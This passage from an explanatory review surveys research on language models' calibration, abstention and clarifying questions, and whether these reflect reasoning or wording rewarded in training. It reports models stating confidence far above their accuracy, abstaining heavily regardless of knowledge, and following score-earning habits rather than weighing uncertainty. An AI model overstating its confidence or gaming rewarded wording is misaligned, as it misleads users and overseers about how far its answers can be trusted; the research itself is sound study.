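Much of this change comes from the model asking more often whether or not the question is ambiguous. A fairer measure of judgment is the ratio of the odds of asking when a question is ambiguous to the odds when it is clear. This ratio is 1.8 for the untrained model, 2.9 for the trained model and 4.0 for GPT-4o. Training improved the model's judgment, but GPT-4o, which seldom asked, was better at judging when to ask.

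### What current models do

Developers train the leading models with a mixture of methods and often don't name the algorithms, so tests of these models can't isolate the effect of PPO on a preference model. They do show whether leading models still fail to hedge or ask when a request is unclear.

Models differ in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using Brier scores, where lower is better and someone who guesses at random and admits it gets 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser.

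Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been there, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. On these, the better models tended to state a probability of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt rather than how uncertain it is.

Newer models also vary in how well calibrated they are. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean.

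Models can greatly overestimate their chances of solving problems in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its forecasts for the 87 conjectures that the researchers counted averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%.

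The selection makes this look somewhat worse than it is, because a list of problems that a model rated as promising will include a disproportionate share of its overestimates. The forecasts were still informative, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70.

Models also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for one ChatGPT model to 63% for another. Removing it raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, partly because a model that never knew the answer couldn't detect that it was missing. The differences between models are much larger, so they probably reflect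 each model's general tendency to abstain more than its knowledge of particular questions.

Clarifying questions are even rarer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests models that operate a computer for simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left something out, GPT-6 Astra asked the user a question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and every other model in 5% or fewer.

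Many of the questions were poor. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Even good questions didn't always help. In one task the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024.

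Not asking can also lead to failure. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated science tasks, once with full instructions and once with part of them missing or contradictory. In 62 cases, the model succeeded with the full instructions but failed with the altered ones, even though it could have asked for the missing part. It asked no questions in 59 of those cases.

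### Reasoning about uncertainty, or rewarded wording

A trained model may hedge or ask questions because it has identified what information it lacks, or because, like the network that asks about any two documents, it follows a rule of thumb that earned a high score in training.

Several results support the second reading. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), six models planned a robot's actions from a picture and an instruction. They declined to act on 41.3% of instructions that named an object missing from the scene, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to more than one object. Both kinds of instruction leave the robot without a definite target. Letting models in the GPT-5.4 family reason more made them decline less often. The Arctic result also supports this reading, since a habit of abstaining would vary between models and depend only weakly on whether an answer exists.

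Damani and colleagues found a better AUROC on unrelated questions, which favors the first reading. The ranking of conjectures also favors it, because nobody could have rated the model's wording on problems that were still unsolved.

A third possibility is that the network has the relevant information but doesn't use it in its replies. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given the question to answer, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time.

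Su and Cardie attribute the gap to rewards for answers that look helpful, but they didn't train a model to test this. The models were also worse at recognizing ambiguity than it sounds, because they often called clear questions ambiguous. *PhantomBench* (2026) found a similar gap with invented concepts, mostly in small open models. The models explained the meaning of a nonexistent concept 33.4% of the time, but only 16.2% of the time did they wrongly say that it existed.

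There is some evidence that models internally represent whether they are right separately from the confidence they will state. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Miao and Ungar found that these two signals lie in perpendicular directions, so one can change without the other.

A good test would use kinds of ambiguity that were absent from training. For example, developers could train a policy on requests with a missing date or place, then test it on requests with an unclear "it" or conflicting instructions. A policy that had only learned when raters like a question about dates should do badly on the new kinds.

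A test would need to pair each unclear request with a clear one that looks almost the same. In the clear version, a user might paste in two documents and write "make it shorter", but have said one message earlier that only the second needs work. Without such pairs, a model that always asked would get full marks. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask a question when the benefit justifies it. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and made the right decision on 84.0% of vague and clear requests together. Other methods with similar asking rates differed substantially in how often they made the right decision.

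The scoring should also check that a question is about the missing information, and should give credit for sensible responses other than asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) separates agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Stating an assumption is often better than asking when a mistake is easy to undo.

Changing the stakes would make the test harder to pass by rote. In the earlier example of the two documents, a right guess earned 10 points, a wrong guess lost 10 and asking a question lost 1. With an 85% chance of guessing right, asking is worth 9 points and guessing is worth 7. If the user is about to board a plane and a question deducts 5 points instead, asking is worth 5 and guessing is still worth 7. A model that weighs its uncertainty should switch from asking to guessing, even though the documents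 and the request are the same.

To learn what PPO contributes, researchers would have to train the same starting model with PPO twice, once on an ordinary preference model and once on a conversation-level reward, and give both policies this test. Wu and colleagues came closest, but the policy in their transfer test was trained with DPO, and they had no counterpart trained on human preferences for comparison.
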